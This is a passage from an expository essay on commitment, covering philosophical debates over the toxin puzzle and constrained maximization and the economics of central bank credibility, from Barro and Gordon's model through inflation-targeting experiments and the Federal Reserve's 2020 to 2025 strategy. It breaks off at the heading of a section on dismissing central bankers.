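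Holton's example of Yuri suggests that Bratman's no-regret condition is too strict as a general test. Yuri loves two women and abandons his commitment to each whenever he is with the other, until neither trusts him. It would clearly be rational for him to settle on one of them. But if he is by temperament content however things turn out, he would never regret switching, so he fails the second half of the test. The example doesn't show that the toxin drinker has good reason to stick to her plan, because Yuri will benefit in future from being faithful, while she gains nothing further by drinking.

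### Dispositions that others can partly see

Gauthier had been developing the idea behind constrained maximization since a 1975 paper, and in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he argued that people benefit from adopting it. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, even when she could gain by cheating them. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for him at the time. If everyone could see which kind of person they were dealing with, constrained maximizers would cooperate with one another and straightforward maximizers would find no partners. If nobody could tell, cheaters would do better. Gauthier thought people are "translucent", somewhere between these two cases.

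Suppose people meet in pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. A person who cheats a cooperator gets 1, each gets u′ if both cooperate, each gets u″ if neither does, and a cooperator whose partner cheats gets 0, with 1 > u′ > u″ > 0. Three probabilities matter:

- r is the probability that a person chosen at random is a constrained maximizer.
- p is the probability that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate. (Elsewhere p is the accuracy of a forecast.)
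- q is the probability that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one mistakes him for one of her own kind and cooperates, so that he cheats her.

In all other meetings, neither cooperates. A constrained maximizer gets u″ as a baseline, gains u′ − u″ when she cooperates with another of her kind, and loses u″ when someone cheats her. A straightforward maximizer also starts from u″ and gains 1 − u″ when he cheats someone. Their expected payoffs are

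constrained: u″ + rp(u′ − u″) − (1 − r)qu″

straightforward: u″ + rq(1 − u″).

The first is larger when rp(u′ − u″) > rq(1 − u″) + (1 − r)qu″. Dividing by rq(u′ − u″) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u″)/(u′ − u″) + (1 − r)u″/[r(u′ − u″)].

With u′ = 2/3, u″ = 1/3 and r = 1/2, the first term on the right is 2 and the second is 1. Constrained maximizers therefore do better than straightforward maximizers only if they are more than three times as likely to recognize one another as to fall for a cheat. If they recognize one another 90% of the time and fall for a cheat 20% of the time, they get 0.45 on average and straightforward maximizers get 0.40. With 60% and 30% instead, constrained maximizers get about 0.38 and straightforward maximizers about 0.43.

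The condition is much harder to meet when constrained maximizers are rare. With the same payoffs, the ratio must exceed 11 if one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, but only about 2.1 if nine in ten are. A small minority of constrained maximizers would therefore need to be very good at telling each other from straightforward maximizers. The condition also takes p and q as given, although straightforward maximizers have an incentive to become more convincing, which would raise q.

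The formula compares dispositions rather than acts. In any single meeting with a cooperator, cheating still yields 1 while cooperating yields u′, so Gauthier needed a further step to conclude that cooperating is rational. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* identifies that step in Gauthier's argument as the claim that once it is rational to acquire the disposition, and the agent has acquired it, it is rational to act as the disposition requires.

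### From a rational disposition to a rational act

Parfit rejected this step. In an example he took from Schelling, an armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and tells the robber to kill them. Since threats no longer affect him, the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

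Parfit likewise argued that the traveler in the desert should make himself believe, if he could, that keeping promises is always rational, even though the belief would be false, because the driver would then take him home. Parfit called a theory self-effacing if, by its own standards, people should believe some other theory, and he did not consider this an objection to its truth.

David Lewis took the same side over nuclear deterrence in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). Gauthier had argued that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy must also accept the acts it requires. Lewis replied that forming the intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are different acts, and that one can be right and the other wrong. He also considered an argument for Gauthier's view. To form the intention, a person has to give herself a desire that will move her to retaliate, so retaliating will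 satisfy a desire she really has. Lewis thought this makes retaliation rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire doesn't fit with the rest of what she wants. He found the paradox entertaining but thought it had nothing to do with actual US nuclear policy.

Gauthier has an answer to the robbery example, since his principle concerns ways of deliberating and the drug stops the man from deliberating sensibly. He has more difficulty answering the claim that a promise-keeper merely has a useful false belief about what is rational. In his 1994 paper he replied that this treats acts too much like beliefs. A belief can be useful and false because its truth doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, but he saw no such independent standard for acts. On his view, the agent aims for her life to go as well as possible. A way of deliberating is rational if using it serves that aim best, counting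 the benefit of acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere promise. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating selects it.

Gauthier conceded that his opponents' view is consistent, and argued only that a theory of rationality is better if it isn't self-defeating. His opponents judge an act by whether it is the best one still available. Gauthier called this standard "success" and denied that it should guide deliberation. The two sides therefore disagree about whether to judge acts directly or through the deliberation that produced them. Gauthier's argument will persuade only someone who already thinks a theory of rationality shouldn't be self-defeating.

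Gauthier's treatment of threats creates a bigger difficulty for the step from rational intention to rational action. MacIntosh (2022) describes Gauthier's 1984 theory as an attempt to justify carrying out both promises and threats, and the 1994 theory as an attempt to justify only promises. Gauthier changed his view because an agent has to keep a promise that succeeds, but has to carry out a threat only if it fails. Carrying out a failed threat leaves her worse off than if she had never made it, so by Gauthier's later rule she shouldn't. Yet making a sincere threat may have been her best option in advance. In such cases Gauthier ended up agreeing with Parfit that it can be irrational to carry out an intention that would have been worth having.

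Gauthier could still count some threats as rational to carry out by considering policies that cover many occasions. For example, a chain store facing twenty shopkeepers earns 40 in total if it shares the market with all of them. If it fights every entrant instead, it earns 5 for each shopkeeper it deters and 0 from each price war, so it comes out ahead if it deters at least nine. On Gauthier's account, the chain can then rationally fight in the last town, even though backward induction implies that it should share there.

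But no policy can make up for the utter disaster that some threats would bring if they failed. Gauthier called these threats apocalyptic and concluded that a rational agent cannot sincerely make them, however small the chance of failure. Kavka's nation, if rational, therefore still cannot sincerely make its threat. Brams and Kilgour had already objected that Gauthier's earlier calculations made sense only if some prior commitment guaranteed that the threats would be carried out.

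Promises whose value depends on luck run into the same problem. Suppose the farmer who is moving to Florida will end up with 8 from exchanging help if he is lucky, which has a probability of 0.8, and with 0 if he isn't. Harvesting alone gives him 5. In advance, the exchange is worth 6.4 to him. In the unlucky case, keeping his promise leaves him worse off than harvesting alone, so Gauthier's rule releases him from it. His neighbor gets 10 from an exchange, 0 if he helps and receives no help in return, and 9 from harvesting alone. A promise that holds only when the farmer is lucky is therefore worth 8 to the neighbor, who refuses it. (Updateless choice, a later proposal, would have the farmer keep the promise either way.)

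Someone who regularly makes such promises could solve this problem by adopting a policy that covers many of them. Gauthier had no solution for a single promise, and he admitted that no account of reasons can guarantee the best result as judged from every moment in a person's life.

### Rachael and Irene

Sugden presented the dispute to economists by imagining two people who receive the billionaire's offer. Rachael, who is rational in the conventional sense, tries to fake the intention, fails, and gets nothing. Irene believes that having formed an intention gives her a sufficient reason to act on it, so she says truthfully that she will drink the toxin, and wins the million. The next day Rachael points out that Irene could still avoid the nausea. Irene asks why Rachael isn't rich if she's so smart, and drinks it anyway.

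Irene's taunt has more force than the one-boxer's. Rachael had a chance at the million because her offer stayed open until midnight, unlike a two-boxer who first hears of the game after the prediction. Rachael can still reply that the billionaire was rewarding irrationality. Sugden thought that Irene's kind of irrationality would often pay in ordinary business too, because she can give sincere assurances where Rachael can only pretend to.

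Rachael can see all this, but it doesn't help her. If she resolves to be like Irene because it pays, then once she has the money she will have the same reason to leave the toxin alone, and she can foresee this the day before. Irene simply keeps to her plans, and not because it pays. McClennen therefore defends resolute choice with a reason that can't keep someone resolute if it is their only one. Sugden called this a "curious stalemate". Wapner (2024) meets a similar obstacle in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, where the best course of action in a formal model is one that a rational player can't use.

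Sugden suggested asking instead whether there is anything wrong with being resolute. If, as Hume held, reason doesn't choose a person's basic desires, then a desire to carry out past intentions is no less rational than any other. Irene dislikes nausea, but she prefers nausea that comes from keeping a resolution to comfort that comes from breaking one. An economist might call this an unusual taste and include it in her utility function. But in Leonard Savage's standard theory of expected utility, the description of an outcome can't refer to the choice that led to it, so the theory can't easily represent her preference.

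This matters for the inflation problem because economists had assumed that policymakers reason like Rachael. A central banker like Irene could promise zero inflation and keep her word without a law binding her, but she would gain from this only if wage setters could tell that she didn't reason like Rachael.

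## Substitutes for a binding rule, from 1983

Economists did not want to rely on finding a central banker like Irene, so they asked whether one who reasons like Rachael might still keep inflation low, either because surprise inflation would leave her worse off later or because the government had changed her incentives.

### Temptation and enforcement

Barro and Gordon's one-shot model gives an inflation rate of b/a under discretion. They also let the game repeat. Suppose the bank announces that it will hold inflation at π*. People believe it as long as last year's inflation matched their expectations. If it didn't, they expect the discretionary rate for one year and then trust the bank again.

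Barro and Gordon call the immediate gain from breaking the rule the temptation, and the later cost the enforcement. If the bank keeps to the rule, its loss this year is (a/2)π*². If it breaks the rule, its best choice is b/a, and its loss is bπ* − b²/(2a). The difference is

temptation = (a/2)(b/a − π*)².

Next year people expect b/a, so the bank's loss is b²/(2a) instead of (a/2)π*². If the bank multiplies next year's losses by a discount factor q, between 0 and 1, then

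enforcement = q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π*²].

The bank keeps its word if enforcement is at least as large as temptation. Dividing both by (a/2)(b/a − π*) leaves the condition b/a − π* ≤ q(b/a + π*), so the lowest inflation rate the bank can credibly announce is

π* = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q).

With b/a = 2 and q = 0.9, this is 2 × 0.1/1.9, or about 0.105%. The table uses a = 1 and b = 2.

| Announced inflation | Temptation | Enforcement | Will the bank keep its word? |
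|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 1.80 | No |
| 0.105% | 1.795 | 1.795 | Yes, just |
| 1% | 0.50 | 1.35 | Yes |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | Yes, since it would choose 2% anyway |

Zero inflation is not quite credible, because the bank gains 2 from a surprise immediately and loses 2 a year later, when the loss is discounted. At the lowest credible rate, 0.105%, the bank's annual loss is only 0.006, compared with 2 under discretion, so a patient bank gets nearly everything a binding rule would give it. If the discount factor q is 0.5, the lowest credible rate rises to 0.67%, and as q approaches zero it returns to 2%. Barro and Gordon expected governments to discount the future heavily in wartime, which would help explain wartime inflation.

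Baddeley (2019), in *Behavioural Macroeconomic Policy*, combined this model with the kind of impatience Strotz described. A present-biased policymaker discounts all future payoffs by an extra factor β. This weakens the enforcement, which lies in the future, but leaves the immediate temptation unchanged. If β is 0.7, the bank behaves as if q were 0.63, and it can't credibly promise inflation below about 0.45%.

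The one-year loss of trust is an assumption. If people withheld their trust for two years, the bank could sustain zero inflation whenever q + q² is at least 1, which means a q of about 0.62 or more. If they never trusted it again, a q of 0.5 would be enough. A longer punishment does no harm in this model because the bank never incurs it. Barro and Gordon compare an endless one to capital punishment.

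Endless punishment is less appealing when people can mistake bad luck for a broken promise. Stokey discusses a model by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe in which a central bank can either fix the growth of the money supply or peg its exchange rate. People can't see money growth directly, so they judge the bank by inflation, which also depends on events outside its control. As a result, they sometimes stop trusting a bank that did nothing wrong. They can see the exchange rate, so a peg avoids this mistake, although it exposes the country to foreign inflation. A bank that could bind itself would choose whichever instrument controls inflation more closely, but one that has only its reputation may do better with the peg even if the peg controls inflation somewhat less closely.

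### Sustainable plans and too many equilibria

V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe generalized the idea in work that Chari summarized in 1988. Their sustainable plan specifies what the government and the public will do after every possible history. Each person's choices must be best given the policies she expects, and the government must never have a reason to depart from the plan, even after it has broken a promise. This resembles subgame perfection, adapted to a large economy in which no single saver or wage earner thinks her own behavior affects policy.

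In the earlier capital levy example, such a plan can achieve the same outcome as a binding commitment. Each person's welfare was 36.0 if the government kept its promise of a 20% tax, 37.5 if it seized all savings by surprise, and 32.5 if people expected seizure and saved nothing. Suppose the same situation arises every year, with fresh goods to store. Breaking the promise raises welfare by 1.5 at once, but a year without savings lowers it by 3.5. The government will therefore keep its promise if q is at least 0.43, even if people lose trust for only one year. Barro and Gordon's bank does slightly worse than it would under a binding commitment, because the loss from losing trust is no larger than the gain from breaking its promise.

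Both models also have many worse equilibria. With q = 0.9 and one year of lost trust, any inflation rate between 0.105% and 2% can persist if people expect it. Barro and Gordon picked the lowest rate by assuming that the bank announces a rate at the start and the public goes along with it, but they had no satisfactory way to determine how long a loss of trust lasts. Ireland (1998), in *Expectations, Credibility, and Time-Consistent Monetary Policy*, reports that any rate of inflation can occur in a version of the model that allows for every sustainable plan.

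Ireland notes that this may be a virtue in a theory meant to explain what happens, since it accounts for both countries with low inflation and countries that can't bring inflation down. As advice, the theory is incomplete because it doesn't show how a central bank stuck in a bad equilibrium can reach a better one. Under Barro and Gordon's rule for expectations, people react the same way whether inflation is lower or higher than they expected, so a bank can't win their trust by bringing inflation down and keeping it there.

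Chari pointed out that the good outcome depends on people changing their beliefs drastically after even a small departure from the plan. Economists can't estimate those beliefs from historical data, because in a good equilibrium the departure never happens. A government might introduce what it considers a sensible improvement, and people might take it as the end of the old regime. Chari's remedy was an extensive public debate before any policy change, so that each side learns what the other expects.

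### A banker of unknown type

In David Backus and John Driffill's 1985 model, the public doesn't know whether it faces an ordinary banker or a hard-liner who never inflates, and the game has a known last period. An ordinary banker keeps inflation low for a while so that people will think she might be a hard-liner. *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (Barro, 1986) uses a similar model.

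Suppose she serves for ten years, with a = 1, b = 2 and q = 0.9, and people initially think there is a 10% chance that she is a hard-liner. In her last year she has no reputation to protect, so she inflates by 2%. In the ninth year, inflating gains her 2. If she holds back, people enter the last year believing with some probability x that she is a hard-liner. They then expect 2x points less inflation than they would from a banker they knew to be ordinary, which is worth 4x to her, or 3.6x after discounting. She is sure to hold back only if x is at least 0.56. This threshold falls by the same proportion with each earlier year, to 0.31 in the eighth, 0.17 in the seventh and 0.095 in the sixth. Because the starting probability of 10% is above 0.095, she keeps inflation at zero for the first six years. From the seventh to the ninth she inflates with some probability each year, and each time she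 doesn't, people grow more confident that she is a hard-liner.

This also answers Selten's worry about the chain store. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed in 1982 that a small doubt about the chain's motives is enough to make its threats credible. Barro and Gordon knew of that work but did not pursue it in their 1983 paper, because they had "nothing interesting to say" about why policymakers' tastes should differ.

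The model gives a single prediction, but Ireland reports two objections to it. First, if policymakers come in different types, they can't all share the public's aims, which makes it harder to say which outcome is best. Second, the prediction depends on what the other type is like. An ordinary central banker who could be mistaken for one who always delivers 1% inflation will imitate that type, and by varying the other type an economist can bring back a large number of equilibria.

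Ireland's own solution was to give up rational expectations. He assumed that expected inflation moves in the same direction as actual inflation, never jumps, and catches up if the bank holds actual inflation steady for long enough. Under certain conditions, the economy then has only one possible long-run outcome, the gentle and steady fall in prices that Milton Friedman had recommended. A bank can reach this outcome by demonstrating that it will stick to its policy, but output and employment fall along the way in both of Ireland's numerical examples.

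### Changing the banker's incentives

A government can also appoint a central banker with different aims, or pay her differently. To compare these options, suppose that the benefit of surprise inflation in Barro and Gordon's model varies, with b equal to 1 in quiet years and 3 in emergencies. The two kinds of year are equally likely, and a = 1. People form their expectations before they know which kind of year it will be, and the bank acts afterwards.

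Under discretion, inflation is 1% in quiet years and 3% in emergencies, and people expect the average, 2%. The best binding rule sets inflation at −1% in quiet years and 1% in emergencies, so people expect zero. The falling prices in quiet years reduce employment and look pointless at the time. Barro and Gordon call this "biting the bullet." If the bank kept prices steady in quiet years and still delivered 1% in emergencies, people would expect 0.5%, and the emergency surprise would be half as large. The bank's average loss would be −0.25, compared with −0.5 under the best rule, where a negative loss is an improvement on zero inflation every year. The best rule therefore makes quiet years worse to make emergencies better, and once the bank learns that the year is quiet, it has a reason to break the rule.

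Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that the government appoint a conservative central banker, who dislikes inflation more than society does, and leave her free to act. If she behaves as if a were 5, she delivers 0.2% inflation in quiet years and 0.6% in emergencies. Average inflation falls from 2% to 0.4%, but she responds only a fifth as strongly to an emergency. With these figures, a = 5 is the best choice. A banker who cared only about inflation would deliver zero every year and never respond to emergencies, so the government should not appoint the most extreme candidate.

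In 1995 Carl Walsh showed that a simple contract avoids this trade-off. The bank keeps society's aims but pays a penalty for each point of inflation, equal to the average value of b, which is 2 in the example. It then chooses inflation of (b − 2)/a, which is −1% in a quiet year and +1% in an emergency, as under the best rule. The penalty stands in for the effect of the bank's plans on what people expect, which a bank with discretion ignores. It doesn't change how much more the bank inflates in an emergency than in a quiet year.

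| Arrangement | Inflation in quiet years | Inflation in emergencies | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 1% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Zero inflation every year | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Conservative banker (a = 5) | 0.2% | 0.6% | −0.1 |
| Reputation, with q = 0.9 and one year of lost trust | −0.9% | 1.1% | −0.49 |
| Walsh's contract | −1% | 1% | −0.5 |
| Best binding rule | −1% | 1% | −0.5 |

The table overstates how well the contract works, because its results depend on the government enforcing it. Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that such contracts only move the problem from the bank to the government. Once people have settled their wages, a government that shares society's aims would like to waive the penalty, just as the chain store and its outsider would both gain from cancelling their agreement. It might also dismiss its conservative banker. Delegation helps only to the extent that changing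 a contract or replacing a banker is slower or more embarrassing than changing monetary policy.

### The timeless perspective

Even a policymaker who can commit has a reason to delay the start of her commitment. Suppose the central bank decides to reform after people have set this year's wages expecting 2% inflation. It can no longer change those expectations, so its best plan is to inflate by 2% this year and promise zero inflation from next year on. If it chooses a new plan next year, it will delay again for the same reason, and zero inflation will never begin. Chari describes the equivalent plan for taxes, with high rates on capital now and a promise of low ones later.

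Michael Woodford proposed around 1999 that policymakers adopt a timeless perspective, in which the bank follows the rule it would have wanted to commit to long ago, before people formed the expectations it now faces. It therefore delivers zero inflation this year as well. Its first-year loss is 4 instead of 2, but its choice of policy no longer depends on when it makes the decision.

In Woodford's models the bank also has to honor promises that it would have wanted to make earlier in response to a shock. For example, after a rise in costs it may do best to promise tight policy even after the shock has passed, because people who expect this will raise prices less today. By then, the tight policy serves only to fulfill the promise. A related proposal is price-level targeting, under which the bank makes up for high inflation in one year with low inflation later. It is optimal if people are fully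 informed and have rational expectations, but Arifovic, Salle and Truong (2023), in *History-Dependent Monetary Regimes*, point out that it lacks empirical support.

The timeless perspective specifies which plan the bank should adopt but gives it no new incentive to carry the plan out. In this respect it resembles McClennen's resolute choice. A bank that adopts it gives up a gain available today, so it can't be justified as the best policy from today onward. The proposal also doesn't explain why people should believe the bank has adopted it.

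### "Just do it"

McCallum thought that central banks need none of these devices, because a central banker who understands Kydland and Prescott's argument can see that surprises gain nothing on average and can choose not to create them. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, agreed in a 1998 book. He thought that real central bankers don't try to push unemployment below the level the economy can sustain, which in the model means that b is zero.

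Arifovic and Sargent (2003), in *Laboratory Experiments with an Expectational Phillips Curve*, summarize this view as "just do it". They reply that the theory of reputation does not support it as advice, although the theory allows so many outcomes that a bank behaving this way would be consistent with it. The right choice depends on what people expect. If they expect 2% and the bank delivers zero, its loss is 4 a year instead of 2 until they change their minds. After that, its loss is 2 a year lower than if it had kept delivering 2%. With q = 0.9, the later gains outweigh the earlier losses if people change their minds within six years, but models in which expectations depend on triggers do not imply that they ever will.

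This reply applies only partly to Blinder's version. A banker who sees no benefit in surprise inflation isn't resisting a temptation, and wage setters who know her aims will expect low inflation from the start. But this solution depends on who holds the office, as in Rogoff's proposal, and the public has to be able to tell what her aims are. McCallum's banker does feel the temptation and declines anyway, so people have to predict her restraint without being able to infer it from her incentives. Stokey adds that a farsighted government suffers if people think a shortsighted one might replace it, and has to distort its own policy to compensate. When that risk is high enough, a simple rule that is hard to change can be worth having, even though the farsighted government would rather do without it.

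### What people do in the laboratory

Since theory permits so many outcomes, several economists have paid students to play these games. In the peasant-dictator game, a peasant decides how many beans to plant, and a dictator taxes the harvest. The dictator sets the tax either before planting, which commits him, or afterward. In *Commitment versus Discretion in the Peasant-Dictator Game*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters (1995) found that commitment significantly increased efficiency. They also considered fairness and trust as explanations for results the theory did not predict. In a later version, the same pair played repeatedly, so the dictator could earn a reputation for restraint. The researchers concluded in 2001 that reputation was an imperfect substitute for commitment and worked better when planting was more profitable.

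Arifovic and Sargent obtained more encouraging results with an inflation game that had no commitment device. One student set inflation, subject to random error, while three to five others tried to forecast it. In three quarters of the sessions, the players learned to reach the outcome that a bank with commitment would have chosen, although some later slid back towards the discretionary outcome.

Duffy and Heinemann (2021), in *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment*, suggest that timing explains this success. Arifovic and Sargent's policymakers chose without seeing the forecasts, so they could not deliberately exceed them. In the one-shot theory, seeing the forecasts makes no difference, because the policymaker can work out what people will expect. But it may matter a good deal to a student playing the policymaker, who sees a low forecast and knows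 exactly how much she can gain by exceeding it.

In Duffy and Heinemann's own experiment, the central banker saw the average forecast before choosing, except in the commitment treatment, where she moved first. The researchers described inflation and unemployment as water in two containers to keep students from bringing in opinions about economic policy. One central banker played with four forecasters. She earned most when inflation was 40 and unemployment was 120, but unemployment averaged 140 unless inflation surprised the forecasters. After each round the game ended with probability one sixth, which corresponds to a discount factor of 5/6. In theory, this was high enough for reputation to sustain average inflation of 40, compared with the 80 predicted for a one-shot game.

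Six versions of the game, run in Berlin and Pittsburgh, had 80 participants each. The seventh had 56 participants in California, and committees of three made the central bank's decisions. The last two columns below show the central bankers' payoffs as a share of the best attainable, in roughly the first and last 15 rounds.

| Treatment | Average inflation | Payoff in early rounds | Payoff in late rounds |
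|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 45 | 87% | 92% |
| Discretion | 75 | 65% | 64% |
| Banker announces a non-binding plan | 69 | 91% | 73% |
| Forecasters learn afterwards what the banker did | 79 | 70% | 61% |
| Announcement and later disclosure | 78 | 71% | 63% |
| Forecasters see economic shocks in advance | 75 | 68% | 65% |
| Committee of three | 67 | 78% | 84% |

Reputation alone did very little, since average inflation under plain discretion was not significantly different from the one-shot prediction. With announcements, payoffs were good at first, but mostly because bankers deceived forecasters. Bankers announced low inflation, forecasters partly believed them, and the resulting surprise inflation pushed unemployment well below 140. Over time inflation rose and payoffs fell. Telling forecasters afterwards what the banker had done made them give less weight to announcements, but it did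 not make bankers keep their word.

By the end, committees came closest to true commitment, but inflation was still well above 45 and only one of the eight got near the ideal outcome. Deliberation may not explain their advantage, because committee members also kept the same role throughout, while in the other treatments a new central banker took over after each game.

The experiment also casts doubt on the usual argument for discretion, that it lets a bank respond to shocks. In theory, the standard deviation of unemployment should have been 12.2 under discretion and 16.3 under commitment, but it was 19.5 and 16.6. Bankers with discretion responded too weakly to shocks, and their changes of strategy added disturbances. If real bankers use discretion this badly, Rogoff's government gives up less than his model implies when it appoints someone who responds weakly to shocks.

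Duffy and Heinemann think their results justify doubts about "just do it". Their doubts apply better to McCallum's version than to Blinder's, because the experiment paid every participant playing a central banker to want lower unemployment than the economy could sustain. It shows that people with this incentive usually act on it, but it doesn't show that real central bankers have the incentive.

Experiments on other kinds of bargaining also find that the ability to commit matters. *The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) found that commitment problems can keep people from agreeing on efficient policies. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) tested Schelling's original idea by letting players commit to rejecting certain offers. Players who could commit used this power against their opponents, but less than the theory predicts.

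## Central bank commitments in practice, 1990 to 2026

The students in these experiments could do little more than announce a plan, but governments can change who decides and on what terms, and many did so from about 1990. New Zealand gave its central bank a published inflation target, at first 0 to 2%, under a law that also let the government dismiss a governor who performed badly. This arrangement was close to Walsh's contract. Other countries also adopted targets or made it harder for politicians to overrule the central bank. They hoped this would remove the inflation bias of discretion.

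### Independence and low inflation

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993), provides the best-known evidence for independence. They scored 16 rich countries on how far the law protected the central bank from politicians, and compared the scores with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland scored highest and averaged about 3% inflation. New Zealand and Spain scored lowest and averaged 7.6% and 8.5%. Independence had no clear relation to the level or variability of growth or unemployment. This fits Barro and Gordon's model, in which the extra inflation does not reduce unemployment. It fits Rogoff's less well, because his conservative central banker should make the economy less stable.

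Like Stalnaker's smoker, a government deciding whether to make its central bank independent knows about a correlation, in this case between independence and low inflation, but not what causes it. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and might have insisted on low inflation whatever the law said about the central bank. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that where banks and other financial firms dislike inflation and have political influence, they secure both an independent central bank and low inflation. If so, a law granting independence would do little to lower inflation in a country without such a lobby.

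Studies of larger samples found a weaker link between independence and low inflation. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) studied up to 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with low inflation in rich countries but not in poor ones. In poor countries, how often the government replaced the central bank governor was a better predictor of inflation. But governments also dismiss governors because inflation is high, so causation may run the other way. Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, compared 62 countries, controlling for openness to trade, public debt and past inflation, and found that independence made little difference.

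A sudden change in the law is more informative. In May 1997, days after winning an election, Britain's Labour government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Investors' expectations of long-run inflation, inferred from bond prices, soon fell by roughly half a percentage point. The country's history and its financial lobby had not changed that month, so the announcement probably caused most of the fall. The evidence for inflation targets is less favorable. Ball and Sheridan (2005) compared seven rich countries that adopted them with thirteen that did not. Inflation fell further in the seven, but it had also started higher, and once they allowed for this, the targets had no clear benefit.

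The law also doesn't show how often politicians pressure a central bank. Carola Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, searched country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. In a typical year, politicians pressured about a tenth of them, including some with strong legal protection, and nearly always for looser policy. Thomas Drechsel (2024) counted personal contacts between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Many contacts are harmless, so he used Richard Nixon's well-documented campaign for easy money before the 1972 election to identify the effect of pressure. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, eventually raises prices by about 7 or 8% without raising output. The effect is large, but the estimate relies heavily on one episode, in a decade that also had oil shocks and the end of fixed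 exchange rates.

### Promising low rates after a slump

An independent central bank can also have the opposite problem, needing people to expect more inflation. It can't push interest rates far below zero, because people can hold cash instead. If it wants to go lower in a deep slump, its remaining option is to change what people expect it to do later. Paulson (2026), in *Monetary Policy Communication*, explains that these expectations matter because the Federal Reserve controls an overnight rate, while families borrow for 30 years to buy a house. What they pay depends on where lenders expect the overnight rate to go.

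Paul Krugman wrote in 1998 that a central bank facing a slump with its interest rate already at zero must "credibly promise to be irresponsible". Suppose spending is 4% below normal this year. The bank can push spending above normal next year by keeping rates low after the recovery, and each 1% of extra spending that people expect next year leads them to spend 1% more now. If the bank wants to minimize the sum of the squares of the two years' gaps from normal spending, its best plan is to promise a 2% boom next year, which would halve this year's slump.

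| Bank's loss | People expect a 2% boom | People expect no boom |
|---|---|---|
| Bank keeps rates low and delivers the boom | 8 | 20 |
| Bank raises rates as soon as the slump ends | 4 | 16 |

Once the slump is over, raising rates reduces the bank's loss by 4 whatever people expected. Being believed reduces it by 12. Keeping the promise is therefore the better policy ex ante, by the formula from the Friday bonus case, if people's forecasts are right more than two thirds of the time. But people who work out the bank's incentives will expect it to raise rates, which leaves it with a loss of 16.

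A central bank that promises higher inflation is tempted to deliver less than it promised, whereas Barro and Gordon's bank was tempted to deliver more. Rogoff's conservative central banker is therefore the wrong person to make this promise, because nobody will believe that she would tolerate a boom.

Central banks call statements about future interest rates forward guidance. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguished two kinds. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle, is a forecast of what the bank will probably want to do. Odyssean guidance, named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast, is a promise to do something the bank may later not want to do. The same statement can be read either way. In August 2011, the Fed wrote that economic conditions were likely to warrant exceptionally low rates at least through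 mid-2013. A firm that read this as a forecast of two bad years might cut its investment, while one that read it as a promise of low rates would have a reason to borrow.

In December 2012 the Fed tied its guidance to economic conditions instead of a date. It expected to keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5% and projected inflation one to two years ahead was no more than 2.5%. Unemployment fell below 6.5% in the spring of 2014, but the Fed did not raise rates until December 2015. Inflation was below 2% for nearly the whole period, so the Fed had reasons to wait even without a promise. The delay therefore doesn't show that it would have kept a promise it had reason to break.

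### Average inflation targeting, 2020 to 2025

In August 2020 the Fed added a promise of this kind to its general strategy. It would seek inflation that averaged 2% over time, and after a long period below 2% it would probably aim for inflation moderately above 2% for a while. If inflation had run at 1.5% for four years, four years at 2.5% would restore the average. People who believed the promise would expect higher inflation after a slump, which would make borrowing during the slump cheaper in real terms.

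The promised overshoot is time-inconsistent for the same reason as the promised boom. Once inflation is back at 2% and unemployment is low, the extra half point of inflation serves only to keep an old promise. A bank following Woodford's timeless perspective would deliver it anyway. But the Fed never said over how many years it would calculate the average or how large an overshoot it would accept, and its chair, Jerome Powell, said it was not tying itself to a formula. This left room for judgment, but it also made a breach almost impossible to detect, whereas Kydland and Prescott had wanted rules whose breach would be obvious.

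Then inflation rose much further than anyone had planned, as the pandemic disrupted supply, governments spent heavily and war raised energy prices. The Fed's preferred measure, the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), showed inflation reaching about 7% in 2022, so the Fed never had to decide whether to let it run at 2.5% to keep a promise.

In September 2020, the Fed said that rates would stay near zero until the economy reached full employment and inflation was on track to exceed 2% moderately for some time. It first raised rates in March 2022, with inflation above 6%. Critics complained that it had stuck to its guidance for too long. Christina and David Romer argued in 2026 that the experience supports the view that forward guidance can keep a central bank from reacting quickly. It is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to guidance, because the Fed also wrongly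 forecast that the inflation would soon pass, which was itself a reason to wait.

In August 2025 the Fed dropped average inflation targeting, along with the promised overshoot, and returned to an ordinary 2% target. Powell remarked that there had been "nothing intentional or moderate" about the inflation that arrived. The Fed broke no promise, since inflation had been too high for years and no overshoot was due. But the change may make the next such promise harder to believe. The Fed reviews its strategy about every five years, so people in a future slump will know that a review could cancel the overshoot before it happens.

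### Who can dismiss a central banker

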